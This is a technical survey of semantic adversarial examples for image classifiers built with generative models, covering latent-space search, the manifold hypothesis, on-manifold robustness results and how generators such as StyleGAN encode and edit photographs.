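# Semantic adversarial examples made with generative models, and why their edits are hard to control

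## What semantic adversarial examples are

A semantic adversarial example is an image with a visible change that people can name, such as a smile or a turned head, that an image classifier mislabels even though the change does not affect the correct label. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers make many semantic adversarial examples with generative models, which are networks that have learned from a large collection of photographs to produce new images like them. This report focuses on their use in testing, where someone who has trained a classifier can use a generative model to find out which ordinary changes in a picture cause the classifier to mislabel it.

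A face-recognition model correctly identifies a woman from a photograph in which she has a neutral expression. One way to make the model fail is to add faint noise to the pixels, computed by an algorithm for that photograph and that model. The result looks the same as the original, but the model returns somebody else's name. Another way is to change her expression to a smile. Her colleagues would still recognise her and could say what had changed. If the model misidentifies the smiling face, it has failed on a picture that a camera might take in everyday use.

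The smile example makes these attacks look slightly more effective than they are. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) fooled face-verification models with edits to single attributes, mostly expression and hair colour. But their search could set the blend between the original and the edited face separately at every position of an internal feature map, which gave it much more freedom than changing only a smile would. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), the search could change only the smile, and fooling the model apparently took extreme edits, with the mouth gaping or shut unusually tight.

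### The problem in pixels and the problem in latent codes

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone designs to make a model err although it resembles a valid input to a human. Call the model under test the target classifier, and write it as a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, a list of $n$ pixel values, to one of $k$ labels. The older problem is to find the smallest change to the pixels that alters the answer:

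$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pixel perturbation, one number for each pixel value, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size under a norm, a rule that turns the list into a single number. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe the three norms in common use: $L_0$ counts the altered values, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value. Many attacks instead fix a norm bound, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show an image of a robin that the network VGG-19 classifies correctly with 98.23% confidence but misclassifies after a change of at most 4/255 per pixel.

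The bound also means the original label still applies. A picture of a robin still shows a robin if no pixel has changed by more than 4/255, so a computer can generate and count thousands of failures without anyone checking the images.

Now suppose the tester has a generator $G$, a learned network that turns a latent code (a list of numbers) into an image, and has found a code $z$ for which $G(z)$ closely reproduces the photograph $x$. The perturbation moves from the pixels to the code:

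$$\min_{w}\ \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z+w))\neq y \ \text{ and } \ o(G(z+w))=y$$

The displacement $w$ has one number for each number in the latent code, $y$ is the correct label of the photograph, and $o$ is the label that people would give. To change only one attribute, the tester allows movement along a single editing direction $d$, a direction in latent space along which, say, the smile grows. Then $w=\lambda d$, and the tester only has to search over one number, $\lambda$, whereas a colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, the size of the faces in *SemanticAdv*, has 37,632 pixel values to perturb. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile detector on faces edited as $G(z+\lambda d)$, with $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. The generator of Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic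 Adversarial Attacks*, instead takes the photograph and a list of attribute strengths.

The drawback is that the condition on $o$ becomes harder to check. A network turns $w$ into the image, so a small $w$ does not guarantee a small change in the image, and the original label may no longer apply. No formula computes $o$. A search program can approximate it with a second classifier, for example, but people still have to look at the images.

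How the tester searches depends on their access to the classifier. Wiyatno and colleagues define the white-box setting as one where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how a slight increase in each number in $\delta$ or $w$ would change the classifier's output. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the outputs. People who test their own classifier normally have white-box access, but an outsider can do harm without it. Qiu and colleagues edited faces to fool a model they held, then submitted them to a commercial face-verification service they could not inspect. They report a success rate of 67.7%.

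### How a generator turns random numbers into an image

So far we have assumed that the generator $G$ is given. Nearly all the generators in this literature use one of three designs, which differ in where the latent code is located and how it is recovered from a photograph.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator receives a code of random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real photograph or a generated image and outputs a score for how real it looks. Training adjusts $D$ to pull the two sets of scores apart and adjusts $G$ to raise the scores of its own images:

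$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over photographs or over random codes. (Denton and colleagues use this version, with an added penalty that keeps the training stable.) Once training ends the discriminator has no further part, and a single pass through $G$ takes a code to an image. A plain GAN offers no way back from an image to its code. Denton and colleagues built one by generating images from known codes and training a separate encoder to recover the codes.

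A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a built-in encoder that compresses a photograph into a code. Its generator, called the decoder, expands the code into an image again. For each photograph, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the code, which together define a small cloud of possible codes. During training, the decoder receives one code drawn at random from this cloud. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises clouds that stray from a standard normal distribution. As a result, the clouds crowd together around the origin with few gaps between them, so a random draw from the normal distribution tends to decode to a plausible image.

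A diffusion model works by repeated correction where a GAN maps noise to an image in one go, a contrast that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) draws between diffusion and the classical generators. During training, a program mixes photographs with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

with $\bar\alpha_t$ falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, until almost nothing of the photograph remains. (This $\epsilon$ is a whole image of noise and has nothing to do with the norm bound.) A network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats, so that coarse shapes appear before fine detail.

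Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run this process on the compressed code of a VAE and decode only at the end. Papers therefore use "latent code" for either the compressed code or the noise from which the steps start. DDIM, a deterministic sampling method, adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Running its steps in reverse gives a code for a real photograph, as *DIA* (2025) describes. A common method in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, recovers the code of a clean image in this way and then alters it by following the gradient of the classifier's loss back through the denoising steps. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses nearly the same formulation of the latent problem. Its program starts from the code of a driving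 scene and searches nearby for a code whose decoded images mislead a road-mapping model while the road layout stays the same.

### Pixel-bounded, unrestricted and semantic

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people and whose correct label $o(x)$ differs from the classifier's label $f(x)$. The definition doesn't require a starting photograph. A pixel-bounded adversarial example must also be within distance $\epsilon$ of a test image that has the same correct label and that the classifier gets right. Every pixel-bounded example is therefore also an unrestricted one, but not vice versa.

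A semantic adversarial example is an unrestricted adversarial example made by editing a particular image in a way that one can describe in words. If a generator makes a handwritten 7 from scratch and a classifier labels it a 1, the image is unrestricted but not semantic. There is no edit to name, so the tester learns less about the cause of the error.

Without a norm bound, the correct label of an altered image needs more careful checking. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. Semantic edits need the same care, and the edited attribute must also suit the task. Adding a smile is a fair test of face recognition, but it changes the correct label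 for a smile detector, so a changed answer there is not an error. Denton and colleagues therefore tested whether their smile detector reacted to attributes that should make no difference, such as facial hair.

Authors do not consistently distinguish "semantic" from "unrestricted" adversarial examples. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) introduced the first term for recoloured photographs in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They excluded an early GAN method by Zhao and colleagues because its images might no longer belong to the original class. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating unrestricted adversarial examples with human raters, lists Hosseini and Poovendran's recolouring method as the first colour-based unrestricted attack.

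### Changes that need no generator

Hosseini and Poovendran changed the colours of images without using a generative model. They described each pixel by hue, saturation and value (roughly its colour, colourfulness and brightness), then shifted the hue of the whole image by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving the brightness unchanged. They expected the correct label to stay the same because of shape bias, the human tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image, and the accuracy of a VGG16 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. That is a worst-case figure, since an image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies any one of its shifted versions, but more than 14% of the images failed on the first try.

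Rotation and translation are similar. A person writes down the transformation, which has two or three parameters, so the tester knows exactly what changed. This only works for transformations that somebody can write down. There is a formula for turning a picture by ten degrees but none for turning a head by ten degrees, because the turned head shows an ear that the photograph didn't capture. A generator has to fill in the ear from what it has learned about heads. This ability to add missing content makes learned edits attractive, but it also causes most of their problems, because the generator may add other things too.

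Some methods use a learned network to change an attribute that was chosen by hand. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, recoloured photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, with a pretrained network that adds natural colours to a grey image. The shapes cannot move because the lightness of every pixel is given. They searched over the colour hints given to the network and where to place them. With their preferred settings, each of three classifiers gave at least 99.78% of the images the wrong label chosen in advance. When they altered the colouring network itself, the colours became unrealistic. In one such image, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the image a tench, which is a fish, although the car was still plainly visible.

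### Why a tester wants them

People smile, age, put on glasses and stand in odd light in everyday life, but they wear noise optimised against a camera only when somebody means harm. A tester who cares about accidents as well as attacks therefore has reason to prefer visible edits, as long as the edits stay realistic. The hope that they will depends on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface that a generator can approximate.

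Ordinary test photographs cover some of this ground. But two photographs of different people differ in a hundred ways, and a test set may hold few faces with a given combination of features. With an edit, as Denton and colleagues point out, the tester can make the missing combinations and can attribute a changed answer to the thing that changed. (This holds only if nothing else changed along with it.)

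Robustness to pixel perturbations does not make a classifier robust to semantic changes. Hosseini and Poovendran tested their colour shifts on a network trained to withstand small perturbations, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, hardly better than the unprotected network's. Brown and colleagues make the same point about small rotations. Song and colleagues generated legible digits that fooled even a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. The guarantee still holds, because those digits are outside the set of images it covers.

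None of this gives a failure rate in use, because a search returns the worst image it can find, regardless of how often the camera will capture anything like it.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose a generator that has learned from images like those the classifier will meet. The set of images it can produce, its learned manifold, limits everything afterwards.
2. Find the latent code that reproduces the photograph, a step called inversion. The target classifier should get the reconstruction right before any editing starts, or a later failure may be the fault of the reconstruction.
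3. Find an editing direction for one attribute and move the code along it. The first of the two main obstacles appears here. Changing one attribute often changes others, which is called entanglement, and a face that was only meant to smile may also grow younger.
4. Search along that direction, or over several at once, for a code at which the classifier's answer changes. This goes well if equal small steps in the code produce similar, small changes in the image, a property called smoothness. Its absence is the other main obstacle.
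5. Have people confirm that the edited image keeps its original correct label (the label check), and discard it if they disagree.
6. Count the failures that survive, attribute by attribute, and if the classifier is to improve, train it on images of that kind. After Hosseini and Poovendran did so with colour shifts, accuracy on the shifted images rose to 69.1%, though they expected the network to stay vulnerable to other kinds of change.

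## The manifold hypothesis and what a search on the manifold tests

A search in latent space can return only images that the generator can make, so its results are only as good as the match between those images and real photographs. The usual reason to expect a good match is the manifold hypothesis. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give its simplest form as the claim that data recorded with $n$ numbers often lie on an unknown surface with $m$ dimensions, where $m < n$.

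A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension. A bent wire is a one-dimensional manifold and the skin of a balloon is a two-dimensional one, although both sit in three-dimensional space. An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and the manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on a lower-dimensional manifold in that space, called the image manifold. Its dimension $m$, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways an image can vary and remain natural. For a portrait, these would include the angle of the head, the direction of the light and the width of the smile.

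At any photograph on the manifold, there are $m$ independent tangent directions, which run along the surface. The remaining $n-m$ directions are normal, meaning that they leave the surface at right angles. Turning the head very slightly moves the photograph along a tangent direction, whereas brightening one pixel of the cheek and darkening its neighbour moves it almost entirely along normal ones. If a smooth generator $G$ produced exactly the images on the manifold, the tangent directions would be the derivatives of its output with respect to each number in the latent code. With these derivatives as the columns of a matrix $J$, any small pixel perturbation splits into two parts:

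$$\delta = Jv + \nu, \qquad J^{\top}\nu = 0$$

Here $v$ is a small step in the latent code, $Jv$ is the change this step makes to the image, and $\nu$ is the rest of the change, which no latent step can produce. A pixel attack can use both parts, but a latent search can use only $Jv$.

The normal part of a perturbation is nearly always larger than the part along the manifold. An image with 150,528 pixel values on a 43-dimensional manifold has 150,485 normal directions, so a perturbation in a random direction has less than 2% of its length along the manifold.

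### Evidence that images vary in few ways

Filling a grid with random pixel values will practically never produce a natural image, so natural images take up almost none of the available space. They are not isolated points either, because slightly deforming one usually gives another. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues add a statistical argument. The number of examples an algorithm needs to learn a distribution can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the relevant number of dimensions were the pixel count, no collection of photographs would be large enough, yet generators do learn from existing collections. These arguments make some kind of hidden structure very likely, but they don't show that it is a smooth surface.

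Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tried to measure the dimension. Their method depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. If the images lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many others. On a two-dimensional surface it takes in four times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times. The estimator compares the distance to an image's $q$-th nearest neighbour with the distances to its closer neighbours:

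$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{N(q-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\log\frac{T_q(x_i)}{T_j(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $T_j(x_i)$ is the distance from image $x_i$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. With $q$ between 3 and 20, the estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 9 to 26 for the celebrity faces of CelebA, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, at 150,528 pixel values per image.

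The exact figures are not very reliable. Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images from a GAN, limiting the true dimension by holding most of the latent code at zero. With 10 numbers free to vary, the estimates for pictures of one dog breed were close to 10. With all 128 free, the estimates were between 20 and 32, possibly in part because the generator's images do not really vary in 128 ways. That explanation cannot apply to a second test, in which the researchers added noise to CIFAR-10 along 2,560 directions. The noise guarantees a dimension of at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. Other estimators gave values from 7 to 96 for the unaltered CIFAR-10, although they had also failed to recover the known dimension of the GAN images.

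The measurements support the claim that images vary mainly in a modest number of large ways, but images may also vary in many small ways. Camera noise, for example, slightly changes every pixel, so a careful version of the hypothesis is that images lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it.

A single manifold also has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) saw no reason to expect handwritten 8s and 1s to vary in equally many ways, so in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* they proposed a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions, roughly one for each class. When they applied the same estimator to each class, the estimated dimensions varied widely between classes in five of six datasets, all but SVHN, which contains house numbers.

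Brown, Caterini and colleagues tested whether the pieces are separate using a proof that a continuous generator with a connected latent space cannot produce disconnected pieces. If the pieces are separate, one generator per class should do better than one for the whole dataset, even with the same total computation. On MNIST, using one generator per class lowered the FID score, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 19.1 to 13.5. Splitting the data at random instead raised it to 23.7, so the extra parameters did not cause the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the class-by-class generators did worse, scoring 209.9 against 145.0 for the single generator. The researchers attribute this to having too few images per class. They accept that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may share a piece, and that the dimension may vary within a piece.

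*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) presents the union as a generalisation of the classic hypothesis and cites this study as the evidence for it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues treat the exact, single manifold as a useful first approximation. Others relax it by letting the dimension vary, by allowing sharp points, or by requiring only that most images be close to the surface. If the dimension varies, the edits available to a tester depend on the picture. A beard can be made longer or greyer, for example, but a clean-shaven face has no corresponding directions.

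### A line in a plane

An example with two numbers per data point shows what changes when a search has to stay on the manifold. Suppose that every data point has the form $(z, 0)$, so that the manifold is a horizontal line in a plane, and that the correct label is "yes" when $z$ is above 0. A classifier has learned to answer "yes" when

$$x_1 + 10x_2 > 0.3$$

The point $z=1$ has a score of 1, which gives the right answer. An attacker has to lower the score by 0.7. If the attacker can move in any direction, the shortest step that does this has length $0.7/\sqrt{1^2+10^2}\approx 0.07$. It ends at about $(0.99, -0.07)$ and is nearly at right angles to the line. An attacker who has to stay on the line must move to $z=0.3$, about ten times as far.

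The classifier's errors on the line are the points with $0 < z \le 0.3$. Test data also come from the line, so these are the only points the classifier can get wrong in testing. A search on the line therefore looks for ordinary test errors, and it can find ones that a random sample might miss. The point $(0.99, -0.07)$ is off the line, so it will never appear in a test set. It also has no correct label of its own, so calling it an error depends on the convention that such a small step doesn't change the label.

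More training data would move the threshold towards 0 but would not reduce the factor of 10. Since $x_2$ is 0 at every training point, that factor has no effect on the training loss, and training has no reason to change it. Repairing one fault at a time shows how separate the two are:

| The classifier answers "yes" when | Errors on the line | Shortest step from $z=1$ that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
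| $x_1+10x_2>0.3$ | $0<z\le 0.3$ | 0.07 |
| $x_1+10x_2>0$ | none | 0.10 |
| $x_1>0.3$ | $0<z\le 0.3$ | 0.70 |

Correcting the threshold eliminates the classifier's test errors, but a tiny perturbation still fools it. If we remove the factor of 10 instead, the classifier withstands small perturbations but makes as many test errors as before. This is one possible explanation for why the networks in earlier sections withstood pixel noise but failed on shifted colours.

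### The same comparison with images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made this comparison with real classifiers. Because nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, they began with a dataset whose manifold they had built themselves. This dataset, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it as an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers describe the transformation, and together with the letter and the typeface they determine the image. The program works as a perfect generator, and because it is differentiable, an attack can follow gradients through it without leaving the true manifold.

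They also used three datasets with unknown manifolds: handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CelebA faces, which the classifier labeled male or female. For each class in these datasets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder is also trained to fool a discriminator, which makes the images sharper. A generator trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, so changing its latent code should not change the correct label.

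Their definition makes that requirement explicit. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ is an altered version $\tilde x$ for which

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. In words, the classifier is wrong, and $y$ is still the most probable label for the altered image. The second condition has the same role as $o(G(z+w))=y$ in the latent problem, with the data distribution in place of human judgement.

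Under this condition, a proof by Tsipras and colleagues does not show that accuracy and robustness conflict. They had used a small artificial dataset to prove that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a version that Stutz and colleagues work through, each point has two numbers. The first matches the label ($1$ or $-1$) 90% of the time, and the second clusters around 3 for one label and around −3 for the other. The attacker may shift the second number by 6, which moves a point from the middle of one cluster to the middle of the other. The opposite label is far more probable there, so by this definition the classifier is right to change its answer.

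The attack itself searches for a latent step $w$ that raises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{w}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(z+w)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_\infty\le 0.3$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's code for a test image. On the learned manifolds, the search also had to keep each of the code's ten numbers between −2 and 2, the range that contained most of the VAE-GAN's training codes. For comparison, an ordinary pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

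Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples on all the datasets, but these were much harder to find than pixel-bounded ones. On FONTS the attack turned or sheared the letters. On the handwritten characters it made changes such as removing the tail of an 8, and on the clothing it removed the collar from a pullover. The pixel attacks produced what looked like random speckle.

### On-manifold errors and test errors

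To vary how well the classifiers generalised, Stutz and colleagues trained them on 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. They then recorded the test error and the success rate of each attack on test images that the network had classified correctly. Larger training sets lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. The relationship between the two was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were not close enough to the classifier's real mistakes. The success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed with the test error, except for networks trained on pixel-perturbed images. Both results match the table above and held for several other attacks and network designs.

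Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold "is essentially generalization". As in the line example, test error and success rate depend on the same errors, but they measure them differently. Test error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong, while the success rate depends on how many correctly classified images have an error within reach. In many dimensions, a tiny region of errors can be within reach of almost every image.

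Gilmer and colleagues had reported on-manifold errors of this kind on a synthetic dataset in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), as Stutz and colleagues note. The geometry of a sphere shows how such errors can be rare and still close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, almost every point has a first coordinate near 0. If a classifier is wrong only where that coordinate is greater than 0.2, it misclassifies about three points in a million, and a test set of 100,000 points would most likely contain none of them. Yet half of the points on the sphere are within about 0.2 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

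The effect weakens as the dimension falls. In 43 dimensions, an error region with the same share of the sphere has to start at a first coordinate of about 0.62, and reaching it from the middle takes a step of about 0.66. How to interpret a latent search therefore depends on the intrinsic dimension of images. If images vary in only a few dozen ways, finding errors close to many photographs probably means that errors are fairly common. If they vary in thousands of ways that the estimators miss, a classifier could have an error close to nearly every photograph and still almost never make one in use.

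### Training on the manifold

If on-manifold errors are test errors, then training on them should reduce the test error. Stutz and colleagues adapted adversarial training, which adds a classifier's current failures to its training data, so that the attack moves the latent code:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|w\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+w)),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner search finds the worst version of each training image within a latent distance $\eta$, and the outer one adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to get it right. In practice half of each batch consisted of unaltered images. (Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, use the same distinction to sort training methods into off-manifold and on-manifold kinds.)

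With the true FONTS manifold, this training lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. It also helped with a VAE-GAN in place of the perfect generator. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and nearly vanished on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs imitated the data less well. Stutz and colleagues then dropped the generator on these datasets and searched over predefined transformations (shifts, shears, scalings and rotations) for the ones that harmed the classifier most. This restored the gain and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. The idea of training on on-manifold failures was therefore sound, but the quality of the generator limited the gain.

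That limit was clearest with faces. At 56 by 48 pixels, most of the on-manifold examples on CelebA did not look very realistic, and training on them helped less. On-manifold robustness still improved as the classifiers generalised better. But the study's cleanest evidence comes from letters with a known manifold, and the evidence weakens as the images become more like the photographs used to test face recognition. Later generators produce far better faces than these VAE-GANs did, which may remove part of the problem, but better faces do not show how close a learned manifold is to the true one.

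### Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold?

Many proposed defences depend on the claim that adversarial examples leave the manifold, since a program could then repair an attacked image by moving it back. Stutz and colleagues tested this claim by measuring distances. For each pixel-bounded adversarial example on FONTS, they held the letter and typeface fixed and searched the six transformation parameters for the closest image on the manifold. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about as long as the perturbation. The attack had therefore moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

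The true manifold of EMNIST is unknown, so they approximated it with the flat surface through the test image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from this surface to the pixel-bounded examples was again about equal to the length of the perturbation, and the on-manifold examples were clearly closer. The approximation is crude, but part of the conclusion holds without measuring distances, because certain background pixels in EMNIST always have the same value and an image in which they have other values cannot have come from the dataset.

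A right angle between the perturbation and the manifold is weaker evidence than it seems. Images of 28 by 28 pixels have 784 dimensions, so a perturbation in a random direction would have over 99% of its length at right angles to a six-dimensional surface, and about 97% at right angles to a fifty-dimensional one. The measurements show that the attacked images are off the manifold, but not that the perturbations are any closer to perpendicular to it than random noise is.

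Stutz and colleagues do give a separate reason for such a preference. If training has brought the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image, then a small step along the manifold leaves the loss unchanged. Its gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ then satisfies

$$\langle\nabla\mathcal{L},\,t\rangle = 0\quad\text{for every tangent direction } t$$

so the gradient, which gives the direction of fastest increase, is at right angles to the surface. An attack that follows the gradient leaves at once. The argument is only as good as its assumption, and it fails near any on-manifold error, where the loss has to rise along the surface. In the line example the score depends slightly on $x_1$, and the attack direction is about 6 degrees away from the normal.

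*Adversarial Spheres* is consistent with this. It shows that a classifier can be fooled by points on the manifold, while the distance measurements describe where unconstrained pixel attacks go. Leaving the manifold is also not enough to fool a classifier. In the line example, a step of 0.07 upwards leaves the line just as a step downwards does, but it only raises the score. A step off the manifold is harmful because the classifier responds strongly in that direction, and training data on the manifold did nothing to prevent this.

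All of this evidence comes from small images, and all of it except the FONTS results relies on approximations of an unknown manifold. The claim is plausible for large photographs, mostly because there are so many directions normal to the manifold, but any measured distance depends on the model used to approximate the manifold.

### When the learned manifold is wrong

A tester searches the learned manifold, and the results so far apply only to the extent that it matches the image manifold. The learned manifold may miss some real images or include unrealistic ones.

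A search misses errors on images the generator cannot make, which can falsely reassure the tester. If the generator in the line example could make only points with $z$ above 0.5, the search would find no errors, even though the classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.3. Likewise, a search using a face generator trained on almost no images of headscarves cannot reveal that a face-recognition model fails on them. The best code for a photograph of a woman wearing a headscarf may decode to a similar face with uncovered hair, and the tester would then be editing a picture without the headscarf.

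Unreal images produce false alarms, and a very small inaccuracy in the generator can be enough to cause them. Suppose that the generator tilts the line slightly, so that the code $z$ gives the point $(z, -0.05z)$ instead of $(z, 0)$. The classifier's score becomes $z - 0.5z = 0.5z$, which exceeds 0.3 only when $z$ is above 0.6. A search on the tilted line finds errors from 0 up to 0.6, twice the true range, although none of those points is more than 0.03 from the real line. Worse, if a search starts at $z=1$ and stops at the first changed answer, it stops at 0.6, where the classifier makes no mistake on real data, and never reaches the errors below 0.3. Checking the starting point would not reveal the problem, because the classifier gets the reconstruction of $z=1$ right.

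The false alarms here come from the factor of 10. A classifier without it would give nearly the same answers on the tilted line as on the true one. This suggests that latent searches are most trustworthy for classifiers that withstand small pixel perturbations. For any other classifier, a failure that seems to be caused by a smile may be caused by faint generator artefacts that came with the smile. The search makes this more likely because it selects images that change the classifier's answer, whatever the cause.

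Some unrealistic images are almost unavoidable. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that even an encoder and decoder that reconstruct every training image perfectly may not have learned the manifold. The encoder may leave parts of the latent space empty, and the decoder, which was never trained on codes from those parts, can turn them into images far from the manifold. It is not always possible to shorten the code to remove this empty space. For example, the views of an object turning through a full circle vary in only one way, but they form a closed loop, and a single number can't represent a loop without a jump somewhere. A code of $2m+1$ numbers is long enough to represent any $m$-dimensional manifold without such jumps, but the extra numbers create empty space. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that an image is realistic, because some images off the manifold also come through encoding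 and decoding unchanged.

A generator trained on several classes at once may also learn a manifold that runs from one class into another. Stutz and colleagues tested such generators on FONTS and EMNIST. They cut the largest permitted latent step from 0.3 to 0.1, but some images still crossed into another class, so their correct label changed. Classifiers trained on these images generalised slightly worse than classifiers with ordinary training, whereas training on images from class-specific generators had improved generalisation.

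A tester can reduce these problems by keeping the search close to the codes of real photographs, as Stutz and colleagues did with their limits on $w$ and on the code. To check the result, they measured how far on-manifold examples lay from a surface fitted to nearby real images, and compared these distances with those for untouched test images. The two sets of distances were hard to tell apart when the generator was good, and a gap between them suggested that it was poor. Because the check relies on averaging over many images, it can show that a generator is poor for a dataset, but not that any single edited photograph lies on the manifold.

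## Choosing a generative model and encoding a photograph in it

To test whether adding a smile to a photograph makes a classifier fail, a tester needs a generator that has a control for smiling and a code that reproduces the photograph. Few generators do both well. Generators with convenient controls often produce a slightly different person, and when a generator reproduces the photograph almost perfectly, there may be no simple change to the code that adds a smile.

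### What a tester can change

The code of a plain GAN comes from a space called $\mathcal{Z}$. A tester can move the code in any direction but has to find out what each direction does. A class-conditional model also takes a class label. With the label fixed at "7", new random codes give many different 7s, which suits a tester who wants varied images with a known label. But the label is the only input with a known meaning, and a semantic edit must leave it unchanged.

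An attribute-conditioned encoder-decoder, such as Fader Networks or AttGAN, has a separate input for each attribute on a list. The decoder rebuilds the photograph from its code and the attribute values, and the tester edits a face by changing one value. The developers have to choose the attributes before training and need photographs labelled for each one, so a tester who later wants to change an attribute that isn't on the list, such as head pose, has to train another model.

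Liu, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Conditioned Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*, avoided most of the labelling. They took a trained GAN with a known editing direction, such as one for age, found the code of every training photograph, and measured how far each code lay along that direction. They rescaled these distances to run from −1 to 1 and used them as labels to retrain the GAN, which then accepted attribute strengths as inputs. During retraining they drew the strengths evenly, so that very old faces came up as often as middle-aged ones. With the original direction for glasses, pushing a face without glasses further towards "no glasses" made the person older, whereas the retrained model left the face unchanged.

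StyleGAN, the GAN behind most of the face edits in this literature, offers control by scale. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, put a small network in front of the generator that maps the 512 random numbers of $z$ to another 512 numbers, $w$, in a space called $\mathcal{W}$. The image starts as a constant 4 by 4 grid, the same for every picture, and grows through 18 layers, two for each resolution up to 1024 by 1024. The code enters at every layer, where it sets a scale $s_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for each feature map $a_i$ (an intermediate image inside the network):

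$$a_i \;\to\; s_i\,\frac{a_i-\mu(a_i)}{\sigma(a_i)}+b_i$$

Subtracting the mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ removes the scale and offset from the previous layer, so each setting directly controls only one layer. Karras and colleagues copied the settings of some layers from one face to another. Copying the settings for layers up to 8 by 8 transferred pose, face shape, glasses and general hairstyle. The 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 layers transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers transferred mostly colours and fine texture.

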